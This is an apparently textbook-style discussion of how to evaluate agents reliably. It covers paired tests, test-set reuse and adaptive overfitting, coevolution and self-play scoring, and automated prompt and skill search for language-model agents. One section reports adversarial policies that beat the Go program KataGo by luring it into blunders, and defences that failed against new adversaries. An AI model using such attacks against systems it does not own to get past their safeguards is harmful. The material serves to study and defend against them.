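Agents A and B ran in the same 500 mazes. A succeeded in 80% of them and B in 75%, and they had the same result in 445. Easy or hard mazes raised or lowered both scores together. Taking the difference maze by maze removes that shared variation and gives a 95% interval for the difference of 2.1 to 7.9 percentage points. If each agent had run in its own set of 500 mazes, the interval would be wider, from about −0.2 to 10.2 points, and because it includes zero, the agents might be equally good.

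In general,

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

so pairing helps to the extent that the agents find the same cases difficult. It costs nothing beyond saving the list of cases.

Experimenters can also pair training runs by starting both methods from the same random seeds, but the pairing can fail if the agent and environment share a random number generator. Patterson and colleagues give the example of two networks of different sizes. The larger network uses more random numbers to set its initial weights, so the two agents then begin in different places. Using separate generators for the agent and the environment solves this.

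*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) compares its methods on the same 50 training seeds and reports the average of the 50 paired differences. It also gives an interval for the chance that a new run will reach a later stage of the task. Even if all 50 runs succeed, the interval extends down to 92.9%, so the method may fail in up to about 7% of future runs.

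### Testing many candidates on the same cases

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) advises keeping the test set in a "vault" until the analysis is finished. In practice, people test many candidates on the same cases and report the best, which introduces selection bias. Patterson and colleagues estimate that if 1,000 research teams each tuned DQN's settings on a simple driving task and reported the best average, about 960 would report too high a figure.

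A larger test can compensate if the team lists all its candidates in advance. For a single candidate, Hoeffding's bound limits the chance of an error above ε to 2e^(−2ε²n). For k candidates, the chance that at least one of them has such an error is at most k times as large. This is the union bound, and it gives

n ≥ ln(2k/δ) / (2ε²)

For 1,000 candidates, with ε and δ still at 0.05, the number of cases required rises from 738 to 2,120. For a million candidates, it rises to 3,501. All the scores are then accurate to within 0.05, so the winner's score is too, however the team picks the winner.

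This reasoning fails when later candidates depend on earlier test results. Suppose a test set has 738 mazes, each with one junction where a coin flip decided the correct turn. The designers start with an agent that always turns left, which scores about 50%. They make it turn right in the first maze only, test it again, and keep the change if the score goes up. After they do this for every maze, the agent scores 100%, but it still scores 50% in new mazes. They tested only 739 candidates and saw only overall scores. If the 739 candidates had been listed in advance, the union bound would have kept every error below about 0.08.

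The union bound adds up the risks over a fixed list of candidates, but the designers had no fixed list because each result determined what they tested next. Their final agent could have been any of 2⁷³⁸ agents. If every test has two possible outcomes, 1,000 tests can produce about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sequences of results. A union bound covering every candidate in every sequence would require about 139,000 cases instead of 2,120.

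The same thing happens more gradually when designers adjust an agent after each test, or when an automatic search accepts only changes that pass on held-out cases. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this with a more realistic procedure in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random features and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. They split the examples equally between a training set and a holdout set. Their simulated analyst kept the features that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training set. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on the holdout set and about 50% on fresh data. Because the analyst had used the holdout set to choose features, each one fitted the classifier slightly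 to that set's random noise, and the effect accumulated over 500 features.

### A reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues proposed a procedure called Thresholdout, which limits how much each test reveals. The designers can examine the training cases freely, but they can reach the holdout cases only through a program that works like this:

1. The designers submit a candidate, and the program calculates its average score on the training cases and on the holdout cases.
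2. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold (plus some random noise), the program returns the training average. The designers learn only that the holdout set roughly agrees.
3. If they differ by more, the program returns the holdout average with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout kept the classifier from overfitting the holdout set, and the reported accuracy stayed close to the true 50%. The reported accuracy could be off by up to the threshold of 0.04, because Thresholdout returns the training average whenever it is that close to the holdout average.

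The procedure works because most of its answers reveal almost nothing about the holdout cases. This is easy to calculate for a simpler version that returns only "pass" or "fail". If the program stops after ten failures, 1,000 tests can produce far fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sequences of answers. By Dwork and colleagues' bound, about 16,000 holdout cases would then keep every error below 0.05, compared with 139,000 if any number of tests could fail.

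In theory, Thresholdout allows the number of tests to grow exponentially with the number of holdout cases, provided that the number of overfitted candidates grows more slowly than the square of the number of holdout cases. But the constants are large. For 1,000 tests, a budget of ten overfitted candidates and an accuracy of 0.05, the theorem as stated requires about 69 million holdout cases. Dwork and colleagues say that the settings in their proof aren't meant for direct use, and their experiment used more lenient ones that the proof doesn't cover.

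Many agents do much better on their training cases than on new ones. The CoinRun agents trained on 100 levels had a gap of 33 percentage points, so every such agent would exceed the threshold and use up some of the budget. The designers could avoid this by comparing the holdout average with an average on separate validation cases, which the theorem allows. The budget would then last until the candidates began to overfit the validation cases.

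### Benchmarks that survived heavy reuse

Researchers have checked some of the most heavily reused tests in machine learning for these problems and found that surprisingly little had gone wrong.

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) describes new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs that researchers had competed on for about a decade. The new sets were built by following the original procedures as closely as possible. Classifiers' accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The new ImageNet set had 10,000 images, so chance in sampling them could explain only about one point of the drop.

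Later models lost less accuracy than earlier ones, which is evidence that reuse did not cause the drop. Reuse should have hurt later models more, since years of test results had shaped their design. On CIFAR-10, the best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a much weaker one fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and each point gained on the old CIFAR-10 test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest of their candidate images, they recovered the original ImageNet scores almost exactly.

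This evidence is indirect, because the old and new images weren't drawn at random from a single pool. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, made a cleaner comparison using 120 competitions on the website Kaggle. Kaggle normally splits each test set at random into a public part, used for scores during the competition, and a private part, which determines the winner at the end. If private scores are systematically lower than public ones, that is therefore a direct sign of overfitting through reuse.

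Accuracy typically fell by less than one percentage point between the public and private cases, even among the top submissions. In one competition, entrants made more than 24,000 submissions against only 3,171 public cases, and the leading entries did slightly better on the private cases. Many competitions had gaps larger than chance would explain, especially near the top of the table, but with huge test sets even a tiny gap is statistically detectable.

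One reason may be that the candidates resembled each other, as the title of *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) suggests. A thousand models that make mostly the same mistakes are far less likely to include one with a lucky score than a thousand unrelated models.

### Does this carry over to agents?

This result carries over best when the test set is large and the cases are independent. One exception among the Kaggle competitions had 90 public test cases, another had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people, and in a third the organisers' split wasn't properly random. Tests of agents are often more like these exceptions than like ImageNet. The standard pole-balancing test has 625 starts, HumanEval has 164 exercises, and thousands of episodes may come from a handful of mazes.

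Overfitting also depends on how the candidates are produced. Kaggle entrants usually have a reason for each change they make. An evolutionary algorithm that selects on the test cases is guided only by the score and can make millions of comparisons, so it is closer to the designers with the 738 mazes. However, its candidates are closely related to each other, which should slow the overfitting. Searches over the settings of learning algorithms are an intermediate case. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found some overfitting to the validation score in about 40% of such searches.

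Even where the evidence does carry over, it supports rankings better than absolute scores. Choosing between two models by their ImageNet accuracy would probably have led to the right choice, but the best model's accuracy fell from 83% to 72% on the new images. A drop that large is serious if a claim about an agent depends on a minimum success rate.

A simulator can generate new mazes or starting states with very little effort, whereas collecting and labelling 10,000 new photographs to test an image classifier takes months of work. Designers who test agents in simulation therefore seldom need to reuse test cases. But even with new test cases, they can still fit their methods to that simulator.

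### Tuning a method to its test environment

In reinforcement learning, researchers choose the learning rate, the state representation and many other details of an algorithm before the agent starts to learn, usually by trying out options in the benchmark environment. Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues (2011), in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*, call the result environment overfitting, meaning that the learning algorithm, and not just the policy it produces, becomes specialised to that environment.

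Their extreme example is Mountain Car, a classic task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. An "algorithm" that contains the best policy from the start would beat every algorithm that has to learn one. More training runs or test episodes wouldn't expose it, because it does perform well in Mountain Car and would fail only in a different environment. Researchers can do a milder version of this without noticing, since each adjustment builds a little more knowledge of the benchmark into the method.

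Whiteson and colleagues distinguish overfitting to an evaluation from deliberate specialisation. A method for hovering one type of helicopter doesn't have to work on unrelated tasks, such as chess. It overfits only if it does well in the evaluation by doing worse in other conditions its designers mean it to handle, such as different winds.

Their remedy is to define a distribution over environments and test each method in new ones drawn from it. In the open version, everyone knows the distribution, and designers can practise on as many samples as they like, but they can't know which environments the test will contain. This allows fair comparisons between methods published years apart. The remedy doesn't help if the distribution is a poor model of the real conditions, because designers may then exploit its peculiarities.

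The secret version also guards against that. Designers tune their methods on a fixed set of sample environments and never see the distribution. A neutral organiser then tests the methods in other environments drawn from the same distribution. Whiteson and colleagues think this suits competitions, where one organiser can test every entry at about the same time, but they doubt that anyone could keep a distribution secret long enough to compare methods over many years.

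They tried the open version on a method that adjusts itself to the range of its sensor readings. This ability is worthless in a single environment, because the designer can look up the range and build it in. They therefore created random variants of Mountain Car and two other classic tasks, with distorted sensor readings, different amounts of noise and sometimes random starts. For each task, they tuned three kinds of agent by trying 3,024 configurations of each in 25 environments, then tested the best configurations in 100 new environments.

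The adaptive agent clearly beat an agent with a fixed range wide enough for every environment. It did about as well as a third agent that received the correct range each time, although 100 environments are too few to rule out a modest difference. Whiteson and colleagues admit that they designed the distribution to favour adaptation, but argue that a single environment could not have shown the benefit.

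Averages can mislead when environments use different reward scales. If every reward in one environment were multiplied by a thousand, that environment would dominate the average. For such cases they recommend the sign test, which counts how often one agent beats the other in the same environment. In the 500-maze example, A wins 40 of the 55 mazes where the results differ. If the agents were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 1,000 tries. The choice of measure affected their own results. When they pooled all three tasks, the adaptive agent with the highest average score lost significantly more often than it won against another version of itself.

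Keeping the correct answers secret isn't enough to make a test safe to reuse. The designers with the 738 mazes never saw them, but could fit their agents to the test using only the scores. An organiser who runs several rounds should therefore draw new environments for each one. Scores from different rounds will then differ partly by chance. With 100 environments per round and a success rate near 50%, the difference between two scores for the same agent has a standard deviation of about seven percentage points. A fair comparison therefore requires running the earlier agents again in the new environments.

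## Agents whose score depends on their opponents

When an agent plays a game, the cases it is scored on are its opponents, and in many training methods those opponents change along with the agent. In competitive coevolution, an evolutionary algorithm scores candidates by having them play each other. In self-play, the reinforcement learning equivalent, an agent practises against copies of itself. Both methods supply opponents near the agent's level without anyone having to write them. They also avoid calculating a player's exact average over all possible opponents, which is impossible even in noughts and crosses because it would take games against roughly 3.47 × 10¹⁶² strategies (Jaśkowski, Liskowski and colleagues, 2016, *The Performance Profile*).

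The drawback is that fitness becomes relative. The distribution of cases changes every generation, so the training score S(x) no longer estimates a fixed quantity.

### Win rates without a fixed standard

Suppose a win scores one point and a draw scores half a point for each side. If all the members of a population play each other, their average score is one half in every generation. Even if they all improved until each would beat its distant ancestor nine times in ten, the average would still be one half.

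An agent's score can also rise while the agent stays the same. If it wins half its games against each rival, and harmful mutations then make 40% of the rivals lose to it every time, its win rate rises to 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 100% = 70%. A high score may also come from a weakness that the rivals share. If they all descend from one ancestor that never defended the left side of the board, an agent that can only attack on the left may win nearly every game, then lose to the first outsider that defends there.

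Rock-paper-scissors shows how a population can keep changing without improving. Suppose a win scores 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0, and 80% of the population always plays rock, 10% paper and 10% scissors. Paper scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.85, rock 0.5 and scissors 0.15, so paper spreads. Once paper makes up 80% of the population, scissors scores 0.85 and spreads, and then rock does. After three takeovers the population is back where it started. A record of matches between successive champions would look like steady progress, because each new champion beat the previous one in every game, but every champion scores exactly 0.5 against an equal mix of the three.

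Few games are as symmetrical as rock-paper-scissors, but many contain loops in which A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Experimenters can detect cycling by storing old champions and testing each new agent against all of them. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a new scissors champion beats the stored paper player but loses to the stored rock player. Testing against the archive doesn't measure how an agent would do against kinds of opponent that never arose during the run.

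### Testing against a sample of strategies

Chong, Tiño and Yao (2008), in *Measuring Generalization Performance in Co-evolutionary Learning*, proposed a measure that doesn't depend on the current population. If Gᵢ(j) is the result of strategy i against strategy j, the generalisation performance of i is

Gᵢ = E[ Gᵢ(j) ], with j drawn from a stated distribution of strategies

When an agent's score depends on its opponents, each opponent is a case in the expected performance J. Experimenters estimate J by averaging the agent's score against a random sample of test strategies, and Chebyshev's bound limits the error of this estimate however complex the game is.

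They tried the measure on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. Two cooperators get 4 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each strategy is a table with a first move and a reply to each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. That gives only 2⁵ = 32 strategies, so their true averages are easy to calculate. With three levels of cooperation there are 59,049 strategies, and with four about 17 billion.

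Populations of 20 strategies evolved for 300 generations. A strategy's fitness was its total payoff from playing 150 rounds against each strategy in the population. The table shows how the top strategy did against all possible opponents, averaged over 30 runs.

| Game | Measure | Start | After 300 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two choices | Opponents beaten | 51.8% | 18.5% |
| Two choices | Payoff per round | 3.06 | 2.81 |
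| Three choices | Opponents beaten | 59.5% | 52.0% |
| Three choices | Payoff per round | 2.87 | 2.85 |

The changes in the three-choice game were within the margin of error, but the two-choice strategies got worse. Chong and colleagues attribute this to drift. The populations tended to settle into mutual cooperation, where a strategy that would punish a defector earns the same 4 points as one that never would. Selection favours neither, so strategies that always cooperate can spread by chance, and outsiders can exploit them. Strategies that always cooperate make up 12.5% of the two-choice strategy space but only about 1% of the three-choice space.

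The fall from 52% to 19% overstates how much worse the strategies became. Beating an opponent means earning strictly more than it does, which favours defectors. A strategy that always defects beats 24 of the 32 strategies, while tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, can never beat any. But evolution selected for total payoff, and a group of cooperators earns far more than a group of defectors. Much of the fall therefore comes from judging the strategies by a goal they did not evolve for. Payoff fell by about 8%. Even that is striking, because the search could produce up to 6,000 candidates in a space of 32 strategies, yet it ended with a worse strategy than the best in its random starting population.

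Chong and colleagues also checked how many test strategies the estimate requires. In the three-choice game, they compared estimates from 10 to 10,000 random strategies with the true averages. Nobody can compute the true averages for the four-choice game, so they used a sample of 100,000 strategies instead. The estimated percentage of opponents beaten was off by an average of 1.5 percentage points with 500 test strategies and 0.5 points with 10,000. A few hundred random opponents can therefore give a useful estimate, even when billions exist.

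Most random strategies are mediocre, though, and a tournament player mainly meets good ones. To find good opponents without relying on experts, Chong and colleagues drew a large random group of strategies, had them all play each other and kept the winner. They did this with 20 separate groups, because the top 20 from a single group might share a weakness. For the four-choice game, each group had a million strategies, far more than the 18,000 that a training run could examine.

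Evolved strategies beat a smaller share of these good opponents than of random ones, in both the three-choice and the four-choice game. Their payoffs were generally lower too. But in the three-choice game, they earned more against winners from groups of 10,000 than against winners from groups of 50 or 100, because the winners from the larger groups returned cooperation, which can benefit both sides.

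### Training and testing on random opponents

Chong, Tiňo and colleagues (2012), in *Improving Generalization Performance in Co-evolutionary Learning*, used each agent's average score against a small random sample of strategies as its fitness. This did better than ordinary coevolution on the generalisation measure.

Jaśkowski, Liskowski and colleagues (2013), in *Improving Coevolution by Random Sampling*, thought the result unsurprising. They wrote that generalisation performance is "merely a different name for expected utility", meaning the average result over all possible opponents. Unlike ordinary coevolution, an algorithm that trains on random opponents directly optimises that average.

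The objection weakens the comparison between algorithms more than it weakens the definition, which allows any distribution of opponents. Training and testing on the same distribution is fine if the claim concerns that distribution, but few people want an agent that beats random strategies. The meaning of "random" also depends on how a strategy is represented, since filling a table with random moves produces different opponents from giving a neural network random weights.

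Jaśkowski and colleagues compared five algorithms on the board game Othello. Each player had 64 weights, one per square, and chose the move that led to the best weighted sum. Each algorithm had 120 runs of a million training games, and only the opponents used for scoring differed. The table gives the results from their 2016 paper. A score of 1 means winning every game.

| Opponents during training | Average against random players | Tournament between the algorithms |
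|---|---|---|
| Separate evolving population, plus random players | 0.866 | 0.510 |
| Random players only | 0.862 | 0.474 |
| Own population, plus random players | 0.837 | 0.531 |
| Own population | 0.800 | 0.497 |
| Separate evolving population | 0.796 | 0.487 |

Agents trained only against random players tied for first against random players (the difference of 0.004 isn't significant) but came last in the tournament. The published intervals for the tournament scores are only about ±0.003, but they are probably too narrow because they come from resampling games rather than players. The 2013 experiment supports the broad pattern. The same three algorithms were at the top of its tournament, though the last two places were swapped.

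### Performance profiles

To explain the reversal, Jaśkowski and colleagues introduced the performance profile, which plots an agent's results against the strength of its opponents. It takes three steps:

1. Measure the strength of many opponents by their own average score against random players.
2. Sort the opponents into bins by strength, for example from 0.80 to 0.81.
3. Have the agent play the opponents in each bin, and plot its average for each one.

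An agent's overall average is the sum of these bin averages, each weighted by how common the opponents in that bin are. If one random opponent in a thousand is very strong, an agent that loses every game to these opponents scores at most 0.001 less than an otherwise equal agent that always beats them. Detecting that difference in the average would take an impractical number of games, but it is obvious in the profile.

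Random sampling rarely produces strong opponents. None of the 500,000 random Othello players in the 2013 study had a strength above 0.80. For the 2016 paper, the researchers evolved opponents to be very strong or very weak and collected about 92,000, with strengths from 0.03 to 0.97. Evolved opponents might not be typical of players at their strength. Where random players of the same strength were available for comparison, the Othello profiles from the two kinds of opponent differed by at most about 0.015. The strongest bins had no random players, so the researchers could not make this comparison there.

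The profiles explained the tournament results. Against weak and middling opponents, the algorithms ranked roughly as they did on the overall average. Against the strongest opponents, the two algorithms with the best averages did worst. Players trained only on random opponents fell behind even those trained by plain coevolution once the opponents' strength reached about 0.87, which was the level of the strongest players in the tournament.

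A hand-written Othello player had an even less typical profile. Its average was only 0.787, but it did better against opponents with strengths of 0.90 to 0.96 than against those with strengths of 0.80 to 0.90. An evolutionary algorithm that scored players against random opponents would probably have discarded it.

One experiment used a version of the prisoner's dilemma with nine levels of cooperation, where a win again meant earning more than the opponent. Strategies trained on random opponents averaged 0.968 overall, higher than those from three of the other four algorithms. Against the strongest opponents, however, they scored 0.17 to 0.26 lower than the strategies from all four.

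A profile doesn't settle which agent is better. Jaśkowski and colleagues say that the answer depends on how common each kind of opponent is in the real world, which is usually unknown.

### Frozen agents in a shared world

*Neuroevolution Arena* (Ge and Cheng, 2026) fills a 100 × 100 grid with cells that compete for space and energy, each controlled by its own neural network. Cells gather energy, reproduce, fight and die. Ge and Cheng compared three training regimes: evolution alone, reinforcement learning during each cell's life, and a mixture in which evolution changed the first layer and learning changed the rest. In all three, cells still reproduced and passed on their weights. Ge and Cheng ran each regime three times with a smaller network and three times with a wider one, for a total of 18 training runs.

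With the smaller network, training fitness averaged about 150,000 for evolution alone, 299,000 for learning and 335,000 for the mixture. Ge and Cheng then saved one top controller from each run, switched off all learning and mutation, and put the controllers into new worlds. Of the 198 evaluations, 135 were contests between two controllers, nine had six competitors each, and 54 tested whether a population could recover from a disaster.

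For the two-way contests, they paired the first run of one combination with the first run of another, the second with the second, and so on. Each pair competed in three different worlds, and they averaged the three outcomes into one result. Every combination therefore had 15 results, three against each of its five rivals.

| Training regime | Wins out of 15, smaller network | Wins out of 15, wider network |
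|---|---|---|
| Evolution alone | 11 | 2 |
| Mixture | 9 | 5 |
| Learning | 9 | 9 |

With the smaller network, evolution alone had the lowest training fitness but won the most contests. It won the fewest with the wider network. One likely reason for the mismatch between fitness and wins is that training fitness counted how long a cell lived and how often it reproduced, while the contests counted how many cells each side had over time. With the smaller network, cells trained by evolution alone had the shortest lives but the largest population.

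The ranking is very uncertain. Only 4 of the 15 pairs of combinations had the same winner in all three runs, and coin flips would produce 3.75 such pairs on average. Evolution alone ranked first by winning five pairings, but four of those wins were 2–1. The 198 evaluations don't make up for having only three training runs per combination, and Ge and Cheng decline to name an overall winner.

The choice of worlds also affected the results. Two of the three let the cells cooperate and one let them attack, so the averages give cooperation twice the weight of conflict. The winner was the same in all three worlds in only 17 of 45 cases. The disaster test was too hard to rank the populations, because none of the 54 recovered to the required 5,000 cells after losing 97% of its members.

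### The worst possible opponent

An agent can beat nearly every opponent and still have one that it almost always loses to. Its worst-case performance is

worst(x) = the minimum of Gₓ(j) over all allowed opponents j

A random sample of opponents would probably miss the worst one, so testers have to search for it, usually by freezing the agent and training an adversary to beat it. The agent's score against that adversary is an upper limit on worst(x). If the adversary fails to beat the agent, a better search might still find one that does.

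In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) ran such a search against KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. Their adversaries won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, so its worst-case win rate is below 3%. The adversaries win by luring KataGo into serious blunders rather than by playing Go well, and amateur players can easily defeat them, as *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) points out. As in rock-paper-scissors, the results form a loop in which KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the adversaries, and the adversaries beat KataGo.

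A performance profile could easily miss this weakness. An adversary that loses to amateurs would probably rank as a weak opponent, and its wins would barely change the average for a bin in which KataGo wins almost all its other games. Profiles show when an agent struggles against generally strong opponents, but they can hide its losses to a generally weak one.

The same attack beat other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help. Ordinary opponents might never find it by chance, but people who know about it can use it deliberately. The mix of opponents then changes in response to the agent, so its average score against past opponents may be a poor forecast of its future performance.

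Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, tested three defences:

- **Training on adversarial positions.** KataGo practised against itself from positions that arise in the known attack.
- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** An adversary looked for new attacks, KataGo trained against them, and the process started again.
- **A different network.** A vision transformer replaced KataGo's convolutional network, in case the weakness came from the network's design.

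Some of the defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a new adversary trained against the defended program. *Beyond the Board* (Tseng, Tan and colleagues, 2024) describes the new adversaries as qualitatively different from the old ones, so the defended programs did not lose merely because they had incompletely learned to counter the old attacks. However, the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that defending against any one fixed attack was quick and easy.

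Go should be a favourable setting for a defence because, as Tseng and colleagues note, the programs are extremely strong on average, the task is narrow, and the game is adversarial by nature. Failed defences in Go don't prove that robust agents are impossible, but they show that superhuman average performance guarantees little about the worst case.

Known attacks are therefore poor test cases for a defended agent. Once designers have trained an agent against an attack, its success against that attack is a training result. Attacks borrowed from tests of other agents may also be weak. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested six defences for reinforcement learning agents against 432 attackers, all produced by one method with different settings. The strongest 5% of attackers against one defence overlapped little with the strongest 5% against another. Comparing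 two defences against a single shared attacker could favour the defence that the attacker is less suited to, so testers need to tune the attack separately for each.

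## Language-model agents improved by search against a benchmark

A language-model agent consists of a model and a program around it, which developers call the harness. The harness gives the model its instructions, runs the tools it calls, controls how much of the earlier conversation it receives and determines when a task is finished. Retraining the model is expensive, and outsiders can't do it when a company doesn't release the weights. Developers now often improve the agent by changing the text and code around the model instead.

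A search can automatically rewrite an agent's prompt, its memory (notes from earlier tasks), its skills (written procedures that it loads before starting) or the code of the harness, and keep the versions that score better on a set of tasks. The benchmark score is the fitness, and each task is a case. The changes usually come from a language model that has read the logs of earlier attempts, whereas the mutations in pole balancing were random. The language model can aim a change at a particular failure, but it can also write the answer to a particular task into the prompt.

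McAndrews's evolved pipelines showed how a search against a benchmark selects candidates that scored well by chance. Several studies from 2026 tested whether the gains from such searches held on tasks the search never used.

### One full loop

*Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong, 2026) describes a simple version called RSEA, which evolves a short text in three parts: a general strategy, a list of reusable skills and a "playbook" of step-by-step procedures. The harness places this text in front of every task. RSEA gets feedback from one set of tasks and uses a separate set to choose which versions of the text to keep.

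1. Start with an empty text, and measure the unmodified agent on the separate set.
2. Run the agent with its current text on the feedback tasks, and record what it did and whether it succeeded.
3. Give the same language model a sample of successes and failures, and ask it to rewrite all three parts.
4. Measure the new version on the separate set. If it scores at least as well as the current version, it becomes the current version. If it also beats the best score so far, save it as the best version.
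5. Return to step 2. After a fixed number of rounds, run the best version on test tasks that played no part in the search.

Step 4 is often called a gate. RSEA's gate lets a new version that ties with the current one replace it, so the search can keep moving, but only a strict improvement can change the version that the search returns.

One benchmark was ALFWorld, in which an agent does household tasks through text commands. Some tasks require examining an object under a desk lamp, and the unmodified agent usually failed these. RSEA learned a rule to use the lamp before examining objects, and success on these tasks rose from 6.7% to 26.7%. Over all 134 test tasks, with five runs each, success rose from 64.6% to 69.3%.

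Nguyen and colleagues then repeated the ALFWorld search without the separate set, choosing versions by their scores on the feedback tasks.

| Version | Success on the tasks used to choose it | Success on test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified agent | not applicable | 63.6% |
| Evolved without a separate set | 100% | 66.7% |
| Evolved with a separate set | not reported | 67.3% |

The fall from 100% to 66.7% means that the training score was badly inflated, but the evolved agent still did slightly better on new tasks than the unmodified one and almost as well as the version evolved with a gate. Some of the 33-point drop may come from luck or from easier selection tasks, since the search had only 30 tasks in total and there is no score for the unmodified agent on the tasks used for selection.

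The case for the gate depends more on WebShop, a simulated online shop. RSEA's gate rejected every candidate there that would have replaced the original as the best version, so the search returned the unmodified agent. That agent scored 0.429, while Dynamic Cheatsheet, which has no gate, scored 0.136. But Dynamic Cheatsheet also differs from RSEA in other ways, and Agent Workflow Memory, another method without a gate, had the highest WebShop score (0.460). The comparison shows that ungated changes can greatly lower an agent's score, but not that they usually do.

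### Why the gate's tasks become validation cases

RSEA uses results on the gate tasks to decide which version survives, so the winner's score on them has the same selection bias as the top score in a population. The gate tasks are therefore not as good as test tasks, even though the editor never reads them.

The noise behind this bias can be large. *Trace Evolution Bench* (2026) includes control runs in which the gate scores the same unchanged agent twice on 20 tasks. In three of these comparisons, the score moved from 45% to 40%, from 60% to 45% and from 55% to 30%. If the agent had been edited between the two measurements, this noise could have been mistaken for an effect of the edit, good or bad.

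*Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a reported gain such noise could produce. The study ran three skill optimisers with two language models on three benchmarks. Every search started from the same hand-written skill, which tells the agent to check its work before saying it has finished. The gates used at most 30 tasks. With one of the models, two of the optimisers reported gains of 3 to 17 percentage points on the gate's tasks. On separate test tasks, the sixteen skills learned across the study scored an average of only 0.1 points above the original.

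They then simulated each optimiser's selection rule with candidates identical to the original skill. For the nine skills learned with that model, selecting among these identical candidates produced a gain at least as large as the reported one with a probability of 0.25 to 0.94. The reported gains are therefore weak evidence of improvement, although the simulation can't rule out that some edits helped. Agents using the learned skills also read about 16% more input per task, mostly because the new rules added steps.

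A gate that accepts any candidate with a higher score in a single pass would accept an unchanged candidate 24% to 41% of the time. In simulation, Zhou and colleagues found that requiring the candidate to score higher again in a second pass lowers this to between 6% and 17%. The second pass also rejects some good edits, keeping 55% to 94% of those that truly let the agent solve two more tasks.

*PACE* (2026) describes the usual rule as a long series of significance tests with no correction for the number of tests. Some systems also give the editor more than a verdict on each edit. *VERSE* (2026) shows the editor which validation tasks its latest edit fixed or broke. This feedback helps it write the next edit but reveals more about those tasks.

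The tasks a gate uses to accept or reject changes are therefore validation cases, and the final score needs a third set. *OmniHarness-RSI* (2026) uses one set to guide its editor and a second to judge whether a change is large enough to accept. The test tasks influence neither the edits nor the decisions to accept them. A third set can also be used to check the gate's decisions. In *Self-Evolving Beyond Human-Crafted Experience for EDA Scripting* (2026), where an agent writes scripts for chip-design software, the gate accepted two rounds of changes and rejected the next, which also did worse on the separate test tasks.

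### Gains that shrank on new tasks

Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests agents on technical tasks carried out through the command line. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, 2026) compares three optimisers, each starting from the same agent, on 22 of the benchmark's hard tasks. GEPA has a language model reflect on logs of the agent's attempts and rewrite its prompt. Meta Harness has a coding agent edit the harness. RELAI-VCL can change either, but rejects any edit that breaks a task the agent could already solve.

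Each optimiser had 200 attempts to improve the agent on 12 tasks. The resulting agents then attempted 10 more tasks, twice each, without further changes. The reported percentages correspond to the following numbers of successes.

| Agent | 12 tasks used for optimisation (24 attempts) | 10 new tasks (20 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15 | 10 |
| GEPA | 17 | 7 |
| Meta Harness | 16 | 14 |
| RELAI-VCL | 19 | 13 |

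The published transfer score combines the two columns. GEPA scored 54.5% and the original agent 56.8%, a difference of one attempt in 44. On the new tasks alone the gap is larger, with 7 successes out of 20 for GEPA and 10 for the original agent, but that difference could easily be due to chance. GEPA's prompt is better evidence of overfitting. It grew from 5 lines to 103, and much of the new text consisted of lessons named after individual training tasks.

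Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi work for the company that makes RELAI-VCL. They attribute its good transfer to its rule against changes that break solved tasks. The results on the new tasks give little support for this, since Meta Harness has no such rule and had one more success than RELAI-VCL. In a second phase, the optimisers received all 22 tasks and another 200 attempts. GEPA's score rose to 72.7%, but by then every task in the evaluation was a training task.

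*Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (Piao, Wang and Chen, 2026) used six benchmarks to test five methods that repeatedly rewrite a skill and one that writes it once. Every method used the same language model and the same tasks. The test sets had between 17 and 40 tasks, which were withheld until each method had chosen its final skill.

They compared each skill's gain over the unaided agent on the training tasks with its gain on the test tasks. This matters because a skill may score lower on the test tasks simply because they are harder. On SpreadsheetBench, where the agent edits spreadsheets, the agent with no skill solved 42.5% of the training tasks and 27.5% of the test tasks. A skill evolved by a method called SkillOpt raised these scores to 67.5% and 40%, gains of 25 and 12.5 points. Half of the training gain therefore carried over to the test tasks, although the agent's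 raw score with the skill was 27.5 points lower there.

Of the 36 final skills, 21 improved on their training tasks. Five of these kept the whole gain on the test tasks, 13 kept part of it and three kept none. Ten of the 36 gave worse results on the test tasks than using no skill. The exact counts could easily change, because one task is worth 2.5 percentage points on the largest test sets and 5.9 on the smallest. One of the five skills that kept its whole gain did so by solving a single extra test task.

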